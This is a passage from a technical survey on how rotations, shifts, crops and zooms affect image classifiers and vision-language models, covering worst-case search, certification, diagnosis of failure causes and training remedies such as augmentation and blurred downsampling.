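Worst-of-k, the search that takes the least compute, draws k random edits and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Engstrom and colleagues used k = 10. They first released their results in 2017 and published them in 2019, so the classifiers are old. The table gives accuracy for the standard version of each classifier.

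| Edits | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random edit | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy about as much as a single random edit, and the worst of ten random edits lowered it far more. Measured with gradient search alone, worst-case accuracy would have appeared to be 63% on both collections, when it was actually at most 3% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on ImageNet.

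Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On ImageNet, a grid of rotations alone lowered accuracy to 45.0%, and a grid of shifts alone lowered it to 60.4%. Engstrom and colleagues did not test skews, zooms or flips this way.

### Why ten tries find so much

If a share p of the edits in the range fool the model on a particular picture, the chance that k random tries include at least one of them is:

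1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 20% and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The search is much less reliable when only a few edits fool the model.

| Share of edits that fool the model | Found in 10 tries | Found in 50 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 299 |

Engstrom and colleagues counted how many edits in the grid fooled the classifier on each picture. For most pictures only a small number did, but for a significant minority 20% or more did. Ten tries are enough to find a harmful edit for most of that minority but not for many of the other pictures, which is why searching the full grid found so many more failures.

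Failures cluster in some pictures, as in the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues. On ImageNet, 48% of pictures had no failures in ten tries, but only about 1% would have had none if every picture had the same 36.6% chance of failing each time.

### Many small peaks

A gradient search keeps adjusting the edit to raise the classifier's loss and stops when every small change would lower it. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 90% for the unedited picture, 65% after a rotation of 6 degrees, 85% after 12 degrees and 15% after 20 degrees. A search that starts at 2 degrees stops at the small peak in the loss at 6 degrees, where "dog" is still the top label. A grid search that includes 20 degrees finds the failure.

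Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift for individual pictures and saw many low peaks of this kind. The plots for handwritten digits had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. Researchers who search for harmful pixel noise rarely have trouble with low peaks, because the peaks they find tend to be about equally high.

The angles that fooled the ImageNet classifiers fell in separate ranges. A classifier can fail at 8 degrees, succeed at 12 and fail again at 19. Testing only the largest permitted skew, which looks like the hardest case, can therefore miss failures at smaller angles.

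### Searching a commercial model

For the photograph of a dog on a lawn, a small grid might combine 21 skews from −10 to 10 degrees, 5 crop sizes and a choice of flipping or not, which makes 210 edits. Testing every edit on 1,000 similar pictures takes 210,000 queries to the model, and varying the position of the crop would take more. Worst-of-k with ten random edits per picture takes 10,000 queries, so it is usually the only practical search.

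A search for the most harmful edit picks up a chatbot's random mistakes as well as the effects of the edits. If a chatbot makes a random mistake in 3% of its answers, about 26% of pictures will have at least one mistake in ten tries (1 − 0.97^10), even if the pictures are unedited. Asking about the unedited picture ten times gives a worst-of-ten result to compare with the worst result from ten edits.

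The search also picks out edits that make the original label wrong. If 2% of permitted crops cut the dog out of the picture, they lower accuracy on random edits by at most 2 points, but 50 random tries will include such a crop for about 64% of the pictures. A person should therefore check every edit that the search counts as a success, ideally without having seen the original.

### Worst-case results on newer models

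Wang and colleagues built a search tool called GeoRobust and ran it on 18 ImageNet classifiers, including several vision transformers. They used a narrower range of edits than the earlier study, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels, but they also changed the scale by up to 10%. GeoRobust divides the range into boxes, tests the middle of each, and splits the most promising boxes further. On a classifier that was 74% accurate on unedited images, GeoRobust and a grid search each lowered accuracy to 46%, while a large number of random tries lowered it to 49%.

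The table shows nine of the 18. Its last column is GeoRobust's estimate of how low accuracy could go if the search had missed some harmful edits.

| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Unedited | Worst edit found | Estimated lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| ResNet152 | 60 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
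| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

Even the best of these classifiers lost 20 points. The two large transformers beat their smaller versions, which fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion that networks with more parameters are more robust, but the pattern is weak across families. ResNet50 has less than a tenth of the large ViT's parameters but scored higher. ResNet34 and ResNet50 are close in size, yet their scores under the worst edit differ by 43 points, so something else, perhaps the training, probably matters more than size.

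Researchers have made fewer measurements on vision-language models. *Same Answer, Different Representations* counts how often answers changed, and its counts for Qwen3-VL-2B put limits on worst-case accuracy. The model answered multiple-choice questions about 3,493 pictures and got 61.7% right. With two rotated copies of each picture, its average accuracy was 59.8%, a drop of only 2 points. But 390 of the rotated copies turned a right answer into a wrong one. These copies came from between 195 and 390 pictures, so worst-case accuracy over the original and the two rotations was between 50.5% and 56.1%.

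The difference is even clearer with small shifts. Over eight shifts of each picture, average accuracy fell by 0.3 points, but the answer changed at least once on 16.8% of pictures. Many of the changes corrected wrong answers.

Larger versions of these models were less consistent. Over the full set of edits, the share of pictures with at least one changed answer rose from 37.6% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to 47.6% for the 4-billion version, and from 47.1% to 67.1% between two sizes of Gemma 3. This does not directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the edits included text written over the picture, such as "Answer is X", which a larger model may be more inclined to follow. The count also includes changes from wrong to right.

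Jung and colleagues also ran a worst-of-k search, using small rotations of medical pictures, but nobody seems to have published one for the leading commercial models of 2026.

### The smallest edit that changes the answer

A tester can measure how large an edit has to be before the answer changes, instead of fixing a range of edits and counting failures. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) does this for any combination of shifts, rotations and changes of scale. It needs a single measure of size because a 5-degree rotation and a 5-pixel shift are not directly comparable.

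Fawzi and Frossard measure the size of an edit by adding up the small changes in the picture as the edit grows gradually from nothing, along the path that gives the smallest total. A long move then counts as larger than a short one. Subtracting one picture from the other, pixel by pixel, does not work because once a white shape on a black background has moved far enough not to overlap its old position, moving it further hardly changes the difference.

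The search program lays a grid over the possible edits and works outwards from the unedited picture, always testing the nearest untested point. It stops at the first edit that changes the classifier's answer. A greater average distance from the unedited picture to that edit means a more robust classifier, and two classifiers with similar accuracy could have quite different distances. The grid was coarse, with steps of 9 degrees for rotation, so a smaller harmful edit could lie between its points. The computation needed also grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an edit.

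ManiFool, a 2018 method by Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, uses the same kind of distance but follows the gradient. Engstrom and colleagues object that such a search can get stuck on one of the many small peaks, so it is unclear how close ManiFool comes to the smallest harmful edit. They also find its distance harder to interpret than a range of degrees and pixels.

Also in 2018, Xiao and colleagues moved each pixel by its own amount, keeping the movement smooth across the picture, and optimised the movements to produce a wrong label. The result is a slightly bent picture that no combination of skews, crops and rotations could reproduce. Engstrom and colleagues say the method needs gradients from the model or from a substitute for it. They argue that such an elaborate method is unnecessary because a few random rotations and shifts are enough to produce a wrong label.

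### Proving that no edit in a range works

A search gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a harmful edit might lie between the ones tried. A certificate rules this out by proving that the model's answer stays the same at every point of a continuous range, including a rotation of 11.37 degrees that no grid would test.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) both start from single pixels. As the angle of rotation changes, the brightness at one position in the picture traces a curve. The program samples this curve at several angles and draws one line just below the samples and another just above. Batten and colleagues use bent lines, which fit the curve more closely.

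The curve might still cross a line between two samples. To prevent this, the program calculates a limit on how fast the brightness can change. If it can change by at most 0.2 per degree, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart, then every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a sample, and the pixel's brightness at that angle is within 0.01 of its brightness at the sample. The program then moves the lines outwards to allow for such changes, so the band between them is certain to contain the pixel's brightness at every angle.

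The program then passes the bands for all the pixels through the network, layer by layer. This gives the lowest score that the right label could get and the highest that each other label could get. The picture gets a certificate if:

lowest possible score of the right label − highest possible score of any other label > 0

A picture can fail this check without being vulnerable, because the bands also allow combinations of pixel values that no single rotation produces. Batten and colleagues therefore report some cases as undecided. They tested a small network on 50 handwritten digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, and certified 20% of the digits using straight lines and 48% using bent lines. For the other 52%, the program using bent lines found no harmful rotation but could not rule one out within 30 minutes per digit.

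Cohen and colleagues cut the time needed to certify a digit over 60 degrees of rotation from 211 seconds to 0.4, partly because their program runs on graphics processors. The table shows their results on 100 test pictures from each collection.

| Pictures | Range of the edit | Unedited accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30 degrees | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10 degrees | 74% | 65% |
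| TinyImageNet | Skew up to 2% | 59% | 48% |
| TinyImageNet | Change of scale up to 2% | 59% | 36% |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation up to 5 degrees | 59% | 18% |

The two figures for the digits are equal, so worst-case accuracy on those 100 pictures is exactly 98%. For TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, worst-case accuracy under rotation could be anywhere from 18% to 59%. A 2% skew is a slant of just over 1 degree, about a ninth of the 10 degrees suggested for the dog.

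A certificate of this kind holds without exception, but only for one network, one picture, one stated range of edits and one method of interpolation. It does not cover another photograph, a retrained version of the network, or the same rotated picture saved as a JPEG. "65% certified" means that 65 of the 100 test pictures have such a proof. The method needs the network's weights, so it is no help in testing a commercial chatbot.

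GeoRobust works on much larger networks because it needs only their outputs, but what it calls verification is weaker. It uses the slopes between the points it has tested to estimate how fast the margin can change. If the margin falls more steeply elsewhere, the estimated lower limit can be too high. Wang and colleagues prove that the search reaches the true minimum after enough steps if there is a limit to how fast the network's output can change, but the tester does not know how many steps are enough. On CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by up to 10 degrees, GeoRobust verified 74.8%, the same share that survived a grid search, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the estimate was accurate there.

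Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, acknowledge that their method could in theory settle in a local minimum and give an incorrect result. Cohen and colleagues reject that method as unsound for safety-critical systems. They also exclude randomised smoothing because its guarantee, which is based on a classifier's outputs for many randomly altered copies of a picture, holds only with a certain probability.

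### Invisible noise and a tiny zoom

The faint pixel noise in most other adversarial examples can be fragile. In 2017, OpenAI showed a picture of a cat with noise that made an ImageNet classifier answer "desktop computer". Zooming in by a factor of 1.002 changed the answer back to "tabby cat". In a picture 299 pixels wide, the size this classifier normally takes, that zoom moves the pixels at the edge by about 0.3 pixels.

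Zooming in slightly stopped working once OpenAI designed the noise to withstand it. The researchers optimised the noise over many randomly rescaled copies of the picture rather than a single fixed one, and the result fooled the classifier at every scale they wanted. When they added random rotations and shifts to the optimisation, the picture also fooled the classifier after those changes. A small zoom can therefore protect only against an attacker who did not expect it.

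Developers can also train a network on noisy pictures, which makes it resistant to such noise but not to geometric edits. Engstrom and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, a noise-trained network scored 1.2% under the worst rotation and shift, while a standard one scored 26.0%. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network scored 6.0% and the standard one 2.8%, but the noise-trained network was 12 points less accurate on unedited pictures. When they combined noise with rotations and shifts, the total drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate drops.

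In later tests, training on faint noise again helped little against other edits. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of one ImageNet classifier, and under the worst edit the noise-trained version scored 30.6% and the other 28.2%. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) tested visible edits such as overlays and changes of perspective, and found that this training did not help with those either. A developer's claim that a model is "adversarially robust" is therefore weak evidence that it can handle skews and crops, unless the developer states which edits they tested.

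### When nobody chooses the edit

Searching for the most harmful edit may not matter for ordinary use. A person who photographs a dog at a slight angle has not tried 775 angles to find the one that fails, so random-edit accuracy describes that person's experience much better than worst-case accuracy does.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that even a single random edit lowered accuracy considerably. Their ten-try search also did not adapt to the classifier's outputs, so chance could produce the same errors as an attacker. This shows that geometric edits are a problem even without an attacker, but it is a weaker argument for using the worst-case figure, because accuracy under random edits shows the same problem.

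The worst case matters more when someone can keep trying different edits. Stimberg and colleagues at Google describe people who alter banned pictures until an automatic filter lets them through. To imitate this, their benchmark counts a picture as correct only if the classifier names the right category under each of three edits that were not available for training. These edits are fixed in advance and do not respond to the classifier being tested, so a real uploader has more freedom.

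The worst case can also matter when nobody is trying to fool the network. Cohen and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, want to certify networks that detect runways as an aircraft lands. The camera may see the runway at any of a continuous range of angles during the approach, and good average performance is not enough if the network fails at one of them.

A test with untraceable pictures is closer to the dog photograph example than to the filter or runway examples. The tester is trying to defeat the search engine, not the model, so the main result should be accuracy on edits drawn at random from those the search engine cannot trace. The worst-case figure shows how far a biased choice of edits could move that result. With the old ImageNet classifier, a tester would have reported 63% accuracy using random edits and 31% using the most harmful of 775 edits for each picture.

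## Finding out why a model fails after an edit

A model that calls the dog on the lawn a German shepherd may call it a wolf after a mild crop and zoom. The edit made the dog larger, moved it off centre and removed part of the lawn. It also changed which pixels of the dog fall where the network takes its samples. Any of these changes could explain the error, so the tester needs further edits that make one change without the others. (The half-pixel shift and the comparison of corner fillings should already have ruled out blur and padding. A model may also have remembered the original photograph without recognising the dog, which takes a different kind of test to detect.)

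### Skipped positions

When a picture shifts, the responses of a convolutional network's filters shift with it. Many networks average these responses over the whole picture at the end, which should make position irrelevant. But to save computation, several of their layers keep only every second response (a stride of 2).

The table shows one row of responses from a filter that detects the tip of an ear. The edit shifts the picture one pixel to the left, and the network keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh responses.

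| Step | Original | Total | Shifted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Every second response | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Broad filter | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Every second response | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| Responses below 5 set to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

With the narrow filter, the network misses the ear in the original picture but detects it in the shifted one. The broad filter also responds when the ear is nearby, and its totals for the two pictures still match after the skipping. But networks contain steps that discard weak responses, and after one of these the totals differ, at 0 and 6.

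The broad-filter example comes from *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018), which first gave this explanation for modern image classifiers. Simoncelli and colleagues had given the general warning about skipping in 1992. Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Moving or resizing a picture by one pixel changed the label up to about 30% of the time, depending on the network and on how they made the change.

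Two further results support the explanation. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the output of a network's early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time. The label changed more often with deeper layers, as the skipping accumulated. Azulay and Weiss also trained a small network without skipping, which gave the same answer wherever the picture was placed and was about as accurate as a similar network with skipping.

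In InceptionResNetV2, one of the six, the responses that remain in the last layers are 60 pixels apart. Only a shift by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically is sure to preserve them, which is 1 shift in 3,600. An error caused by skipping should therefore appear and disappear as the picture moves, rather than grow steadily with distance.

### Patch boundaries

A vision transformer does much of its skipping in one step. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) explains that cutting a picture into 16-pixel patches is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that a one-pixel shift changes the pixels in every patch. For example, if the picture shifts one pixel to the left, a thin line at the left edge of the second patch moves to the right edge of the first. The network also adds a position code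 to each patch, and these codes stay in place when the contents move.

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) measured the effect on networks that were leading at the time. They resized 1,000 ImageNet pictures to 256 pixels a side and moved a 224-pixel crop around inside each one. They chose only pictures whose main object stayed inside every possible crop, so the loss of the object cannot explain the results. For each crop they recorded the label and the nearest match, meaning the picture with the most similar embedding among 1,300 others of the same class. The table gives the share of pictures for which no one-pixel shift changed the result.

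| Network | Same nearest match | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46.3% | 86.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 57.0% | 85.4% |
| DINOv2 | 62.4% | 93.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 65.6% | 94.4% |

For DINOv2, at least one of the one-pixel shifts changed the nearest match for about 38% of the pictures, but changed the label for under 7%. A single random shift changed the match 15% of the time and the label 2.4% of the time.

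The gap arises because it takes a much smaller change in the embedding to alter the nearest match than to alter the label. If a photograph of a golf ball has a similarity of 0.812 to one other golf-ball picture and 0.810 to a second, a shift that lowers the first figure by 0.003 changes the nearest match. The label depends on the scores for whole categories, so if "golf ball" scores 9 and the runner-up 4, the same shift hardly matters. With 1,300 candidates all showing the same kind of object, near-ties are common. The search also left out the original picture, so the 38% does not mean that a search engine would fail to find a photograph after a one-pixel shift.

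An edit is more likely to change a model's label when two categories have similar scores. In several examples from Shifman and Weiss, DINOv2's probability for the right label rose and fell repeatedly as the crop slid across the picture. They attribute this to the patches the model divides its input into.

Nobody seems to have published the nearest-match test for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, but researchers have since run related tests on other models. Michaeli and Soudry tried all 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels on XCiT-Small, a 2021 transformer. Its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% when a picture counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every shift. A redesign aimed at the sampling problem removed nearly all of that loss.

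Vision-language models change their answers too. Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted pictures sideways by 4 to 16 pixels and wrapped the columns pushed off one edge around to the other, so no content disappeared. About 8% of these shifts changed GPT-4o's answer, and 19% of pictures had at least one shift that did so. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, similar shifts changed 6.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers. On average, the internal representation of the answer moved by only 4% of the typical distance between unrelated pictures, so a small movement can be enough to change the answer when two answers are close.

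Small shifts most often change the answers to questions about fine detail. On one set of questions used by Rosenfeld and colleagues, they changed the answer at least once for 31% of the pictures with counting questions but only 14% of those with questions about the whole scene. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) suggests that this is because the image encoder divides pictures into patches. It tested how well small classifiers could read the cells of a grid from an encoder's output. The classifiers were more accurate on cells that lay wholly inside a 16-pixel patch than on cells that a patch boundary cut in two.

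*How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026), a study of how much text a model can read from one picture, has the best check. It shrank each picture by 16 pixels, placed it on a canvas of the original size and moved it in 2-pixel steps across the width of one patch. When pictures had a moderately large amount of text, DeepSeek-OCR, a text-reading model, correctly read words at some positions that it had misread at others. Position hardly mattered for pictures with little text.

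A tester can do the same with an edited photograph. If the model is right at some offsets and wrong at others, sampling is the likely cause. Many commercial services resize pictures before the model receives them, so a 2-pixel step in the file may be a 1-pixel step for the model. A tester with access to the network's embeddings can measure the effect directly. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) computes the embedding of the same point in the picture at several offsets, then averages the squared distances from their mean. A result of zero means the patch grid makes no difference at that point.

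### Objects at an unfamiliar size

Convolutional networks have no built-in tolerance of changes in size, so they have to learn it from their training pictures. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues noticed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) that standard training shows objects at a different size from testing. During training, the program enlarges a random crop to 224 pixels a side. During testing, it shrinks the picture to 256 pixels on its shorter side and takes the central 224.

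For a dog 100 pixels tall in a picture of 500 by 500, this gives:

| Stage | Share of each side kept | Dog's height in the network's input |
|---|---|---|
| Training, largest crop | 100% | 45 pixels |
| Training, medium crop | 50% | 90 pixels |
| Training, smallest crop | 28% | 160 pixels |
| Testing | 87.5% | 51 pixels |

In general, if a training crop keeps a share σ of each side:

size in testing ÷ size in training = σ × 256 ÷ 224

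For the medium crop, the ratio is 0.5 × 1.143, or 0.57. Averaged over the usual range of crops, it is about 0.8, so objects tend to look smaller in the test than in training.

If that lowers accuracy, enlarging the test pictures by about 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times should help. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on the same crops at different sizes. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% at 128 pixels to 77.0% at 224 and a peak of 78.4% at 288 (1.29 times the training size), then fell to 76.6% at 448. Larger inputs also contain more detail, but extra detail alone would not make accuracy fall after 288. When only the training size changed, so that the detail in the test pictures stayed the same, training at 160 pixels gave better accuracy on 224-pixel test pictures than training at 224.

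Zooming in slightly can therefore help a classifier trained this way. The tightest permitted crop of the dog photograph enlarges the dog 1.19 times, bringing it closer to the usual training size, so size is unlikely to cause an error there. Zooming out is riskier and also worsens the sampling problem. When Azulay and Weiss shrank pictures to about 100 pixels and placed them on a larger canvas, a one-pixel change altered the label about 30% of the time in the more modern networks, compared with about 10% for pictures near 220 pixels.

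### How many errors vanish under the right zoom

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) looked for the zoom that helps a classifier most. They made 324 versions of each picture, at 36 scales and nine positions, and counted the picture as correct if the classifier got any version right. They also picked out the 36 most useful versions.

| Classifier | Standard crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 |
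|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |

When someone else chose the zoom, ResNet-50's error rate fell from 24.3% to 3.2%, a drop of about 87%. Even AlexNet, from 2012, could correctly label nine in ten pictures this way. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that later classifiers may have improved largely by learning which part of a picture to focus on.

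That reading may be too strong, because the search counts a picture as correctly classified if just one of 324 zooms gives the right answer, which is the reverse of a worst-case search. Random guessing is also a weak comparison, because a classifier that has narrowed a picture down to five breeds of dog will soon hit the right one as its answer varies between zooms. The 36-zoom result is more convincing, although the researchers chose those zooms for how well they worked on the same pictures. Zooming also recentres the object and removes clutter, so the study doesn't show how many of the errors came from size alone.

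For 0.39% of ImageNet pictures, no ImageNet-trained classifier in the study gave an acceptable label at any zoom. These pictures were too dark or blurred, showed an object in a rare form, contained an illusion, or showed several objects when the answer key listed only some of them. The researchers then gathered 10,980 pictures that CLIP got wrong at all 324 zooms, drawing on several collections. The best classifier they tried in 2023 scored 39% on these. About 61% of its errors confused unrelated things, such as a llama and a plectrum, though the researchers estimate that 14.7% of the labels are doubtful.

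To check whether enlargement made the model fail on a crop, the tester can paste the crop, without enlarging it, onto a plain canvas the size of the original photograph. The dog should be in the same relative position as in the enlarged crop. The same parts of the lawn are missing, but the dog is back to its original size. If the model now answers correctly, the enlargement probably caused the error. If it still fails, the cause is less clear, because a plain border can also confuse a model.

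### Photographers' habits

People tend to photograph a dog close up, in the middle of the frame and the right way up. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. Random training crops add some variety, but they are cut from these pictures, so few show a small terrier in a corner.

Azulay and Weiss then scored 1,000 test pictures by how closely they resembled their ten nearest training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. Unusual pictures are often harder for other reasons too, such as containing several objects, so framing may not explain the whole difference.

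Test collections also tend to show objects near the centre of the picture. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers find difficult, but Taesiri and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on it from under 1% to 14.6% by only enlarging the pictures and cropping to the centre. A classifier can therefore score higher on such a collection by favouring the middle of the frame, and lose that advantage when a crop moves the object to one side.

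Position is easy to test separately. The smallest permitted crop of the dog photograph, 1,008 pixels wide, can start anywhere from column 0 to column 192 without cutting the dog. Moving the crop from the first position to the last shifts the dog's centre from 57% to 38% of the crop's width without changing the dog's size. The background also changes a little at the edges, so it is worth testing both crops on many pictures before concluding that position caused a failure.

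Changing a picture's orientation has a larger effect than shifting it. *What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2 embeddings to label the regions of a photograph. After each edit, it moved the embeddings back to their original places before scoring, so they still lined up with the correct labels. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct regions, the score was 0.762 for unedited pictures and 0.760 after a shift that wrapped around the edges. It fell to 0.476 for upside-down pictures and 0.456 after a quarter turn. A version without position codes did about as badly on the turned pictures, so the codes probably did not cause the drop. DINOv2 may still have captured what was in the turned pictures, but in a form that a simple classifier trained on upright pictures could not use.

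Rosenfeld and colleagues also suspect that models fail on rotated pictures because they were trained on upright ones. Rotation disrupted four of the five downloadable models more than any other edit in the study. The researchers rotated pictures in steps of 30 degrees and separated questions that depend on orientation, such as which way a turtle faces, from those that don't. Answers to the orientation questions changed more, as they should, but a considerable number of answers to the other questions changed too.

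Quarter turns are the best edit for this check. If the picture is square and its side is a whole number of patches, a quarter turn adds no blur or empty corners, and the patch boundaries still cut the dog in the same places. The tester can compare dogs with things that have no usual way up, such as coins or pizzas seen from above. If accuracy drops only for the dogs, orientation is probably the cause.

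### Evidence outside the crop

Sometimes the model fails because the edit removed the answer from the picture. If a crop cuts the last two letters off a street sign, resizing or moving the image will not restore them. The loss can be less obvious in a picture of a dog, because a model may rely on surroundings that a person would ignore. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming to the centre helped every ImageNet-trained classifier but not CLIP, which struggled with tightly cropped objects and did better with some background.

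To check this, the tester can keep the whole original photograph and cover everything outside the crop with plain grey. This removes the surroundings without changing the dog's size, position or alignment with the patches. If the model fails on this version, the tester can uncover one strip at a time to find the part that restores the correct answer. If people can answer from the crop alone, the model depended on something the question did not require.

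### Matching the error to its cause

One recovered answer proves little, because a chatbot asked again about pictures it got wrong will get some of them right anyway. The tester can measure how often this happens by asking again about the same edited pictures without changing them. If the model gets 10 of 60 failed pictures right on the repeat and 35 right when the dog is returned to its original size, size probably explains about 25 of the failures. Causes can also combine, so when restoring the dog's size or the missing lawn alone doesn't correct the answer, it is worth restoring both at once.

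| Cause | Symptom | Isolating check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The answer comes and goes as the picture moves by a few pixels | Slide the edited picture across one patch in 2-pixel steps |
| Object size | Accuracy peaks at one scale and falls on either side | Paste the crop on a plain canvas at its original scale |
| Unusual position | Errors increase as the object moves away from the centre | Compare crops of equal size that place the whole object differently |
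| Unusual orientation | Turned dogs cause errors, but turned coins do not | Give square pictures a quarter turn |
| Lost evidence | Errors increase as the crop removes more of the scene | Cover the same area in the original without moving or enlarging anything |

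## Making a model less sensitive to position, size and orientation

A developer who knows why a model fails can change the training pictures, the network or how pictures are fed into it, while someone using a commercial chatbot can change only the picture. Each remedy handles only some geometric edits, and most reduce accuracy, increase computing time or do both.

### Training on edited copies

Augmentation edits the training pictures without changing the network's design. Each time a picture comes up, the program applies a random edit from a chosen range and adjusts the network's weights so that the right label scores higher. The picture keeps its original label, so this works only for edits that leave that label correct.

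Even routine crops and flips during training help a lot. When Engstrom and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifier without random crops, its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.8% on unedited pictures and from 31.4% to 16.5% in the worst case under rotations and shifts. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) found that training with random flips and small shifts cut a standard network's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 9.45% to 5.61%.

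Engstrom and colleagues then trained with random rotations and shifts from the same range as their test. The table compares this with standard training and a third method called "worst of ten". The last column gives accuracy under the most harmful of the 775 edits in their grid.

| Pictures | Training | Unedited | One random edit | Worst edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
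| CIFAR-10 | Random edits | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random edits | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training on randomly edited pictures nearly solved the problem of random rotations on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy by less than 2 points and lowered accuracy on unedited pictures by 10 points. The ImageNet network did better on edited pictures than on unedited ones, possibly because it had seen very few upright, centred pictures in training.

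Augmentation also requires the developer to guess in advance which edits to train on. Engstrom and colleagues trained these networks on rotations and shifts and did not check whether the gains carried over to skews or zooms. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that augmentation can lower accuracy for some classes and works less well for classes with few training pictures.

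### Training on the worst of ten edits

Most random edits add little to training because the network already handles them. In worst-of-ten training, the program makes ten random edits of each picture, runs the network on all ten, and trains only on the one with the highest loss. This makes training about six times slower. Searching the whole grid of possible edits would find edits with even higher loss, but would make training hundreds of times slower.

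On ImageNet, this raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8% without lowering accuracy on unedited pictures. For almost half the pictures, at least one edit still produced a wrong answer.

Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy by a few more points through voting. The program makes several copies of the picture, each rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and outputs the most common answer. With worst-of-ten training, voting raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 56.5%, while accuracy on unedited pictures fell to 74.9%. On CIFAR-10, the best combination reached 81.5% in the worst case.

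### Blurring before the network skips responses

Many convolutional networks keep only every second response in some layers, so a one-pixel shift can make a feature vanish. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) blurs the responses just before the network discards half of them.

Zhang's example is max-pooling, a common layer that takes the larger of two neighbouring values and then keeps every second result. The blur goes between those two steps and replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The input row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and it wraps around at the ends.

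| Step | Original | Shifted one pixel left |
|---|---|---|
| Larger of each neighbouring pair | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Every second value, no blur | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Every second value, after blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

Without the blur, the shift changes the total from 2 to 4. With it, the total is 3 both times.

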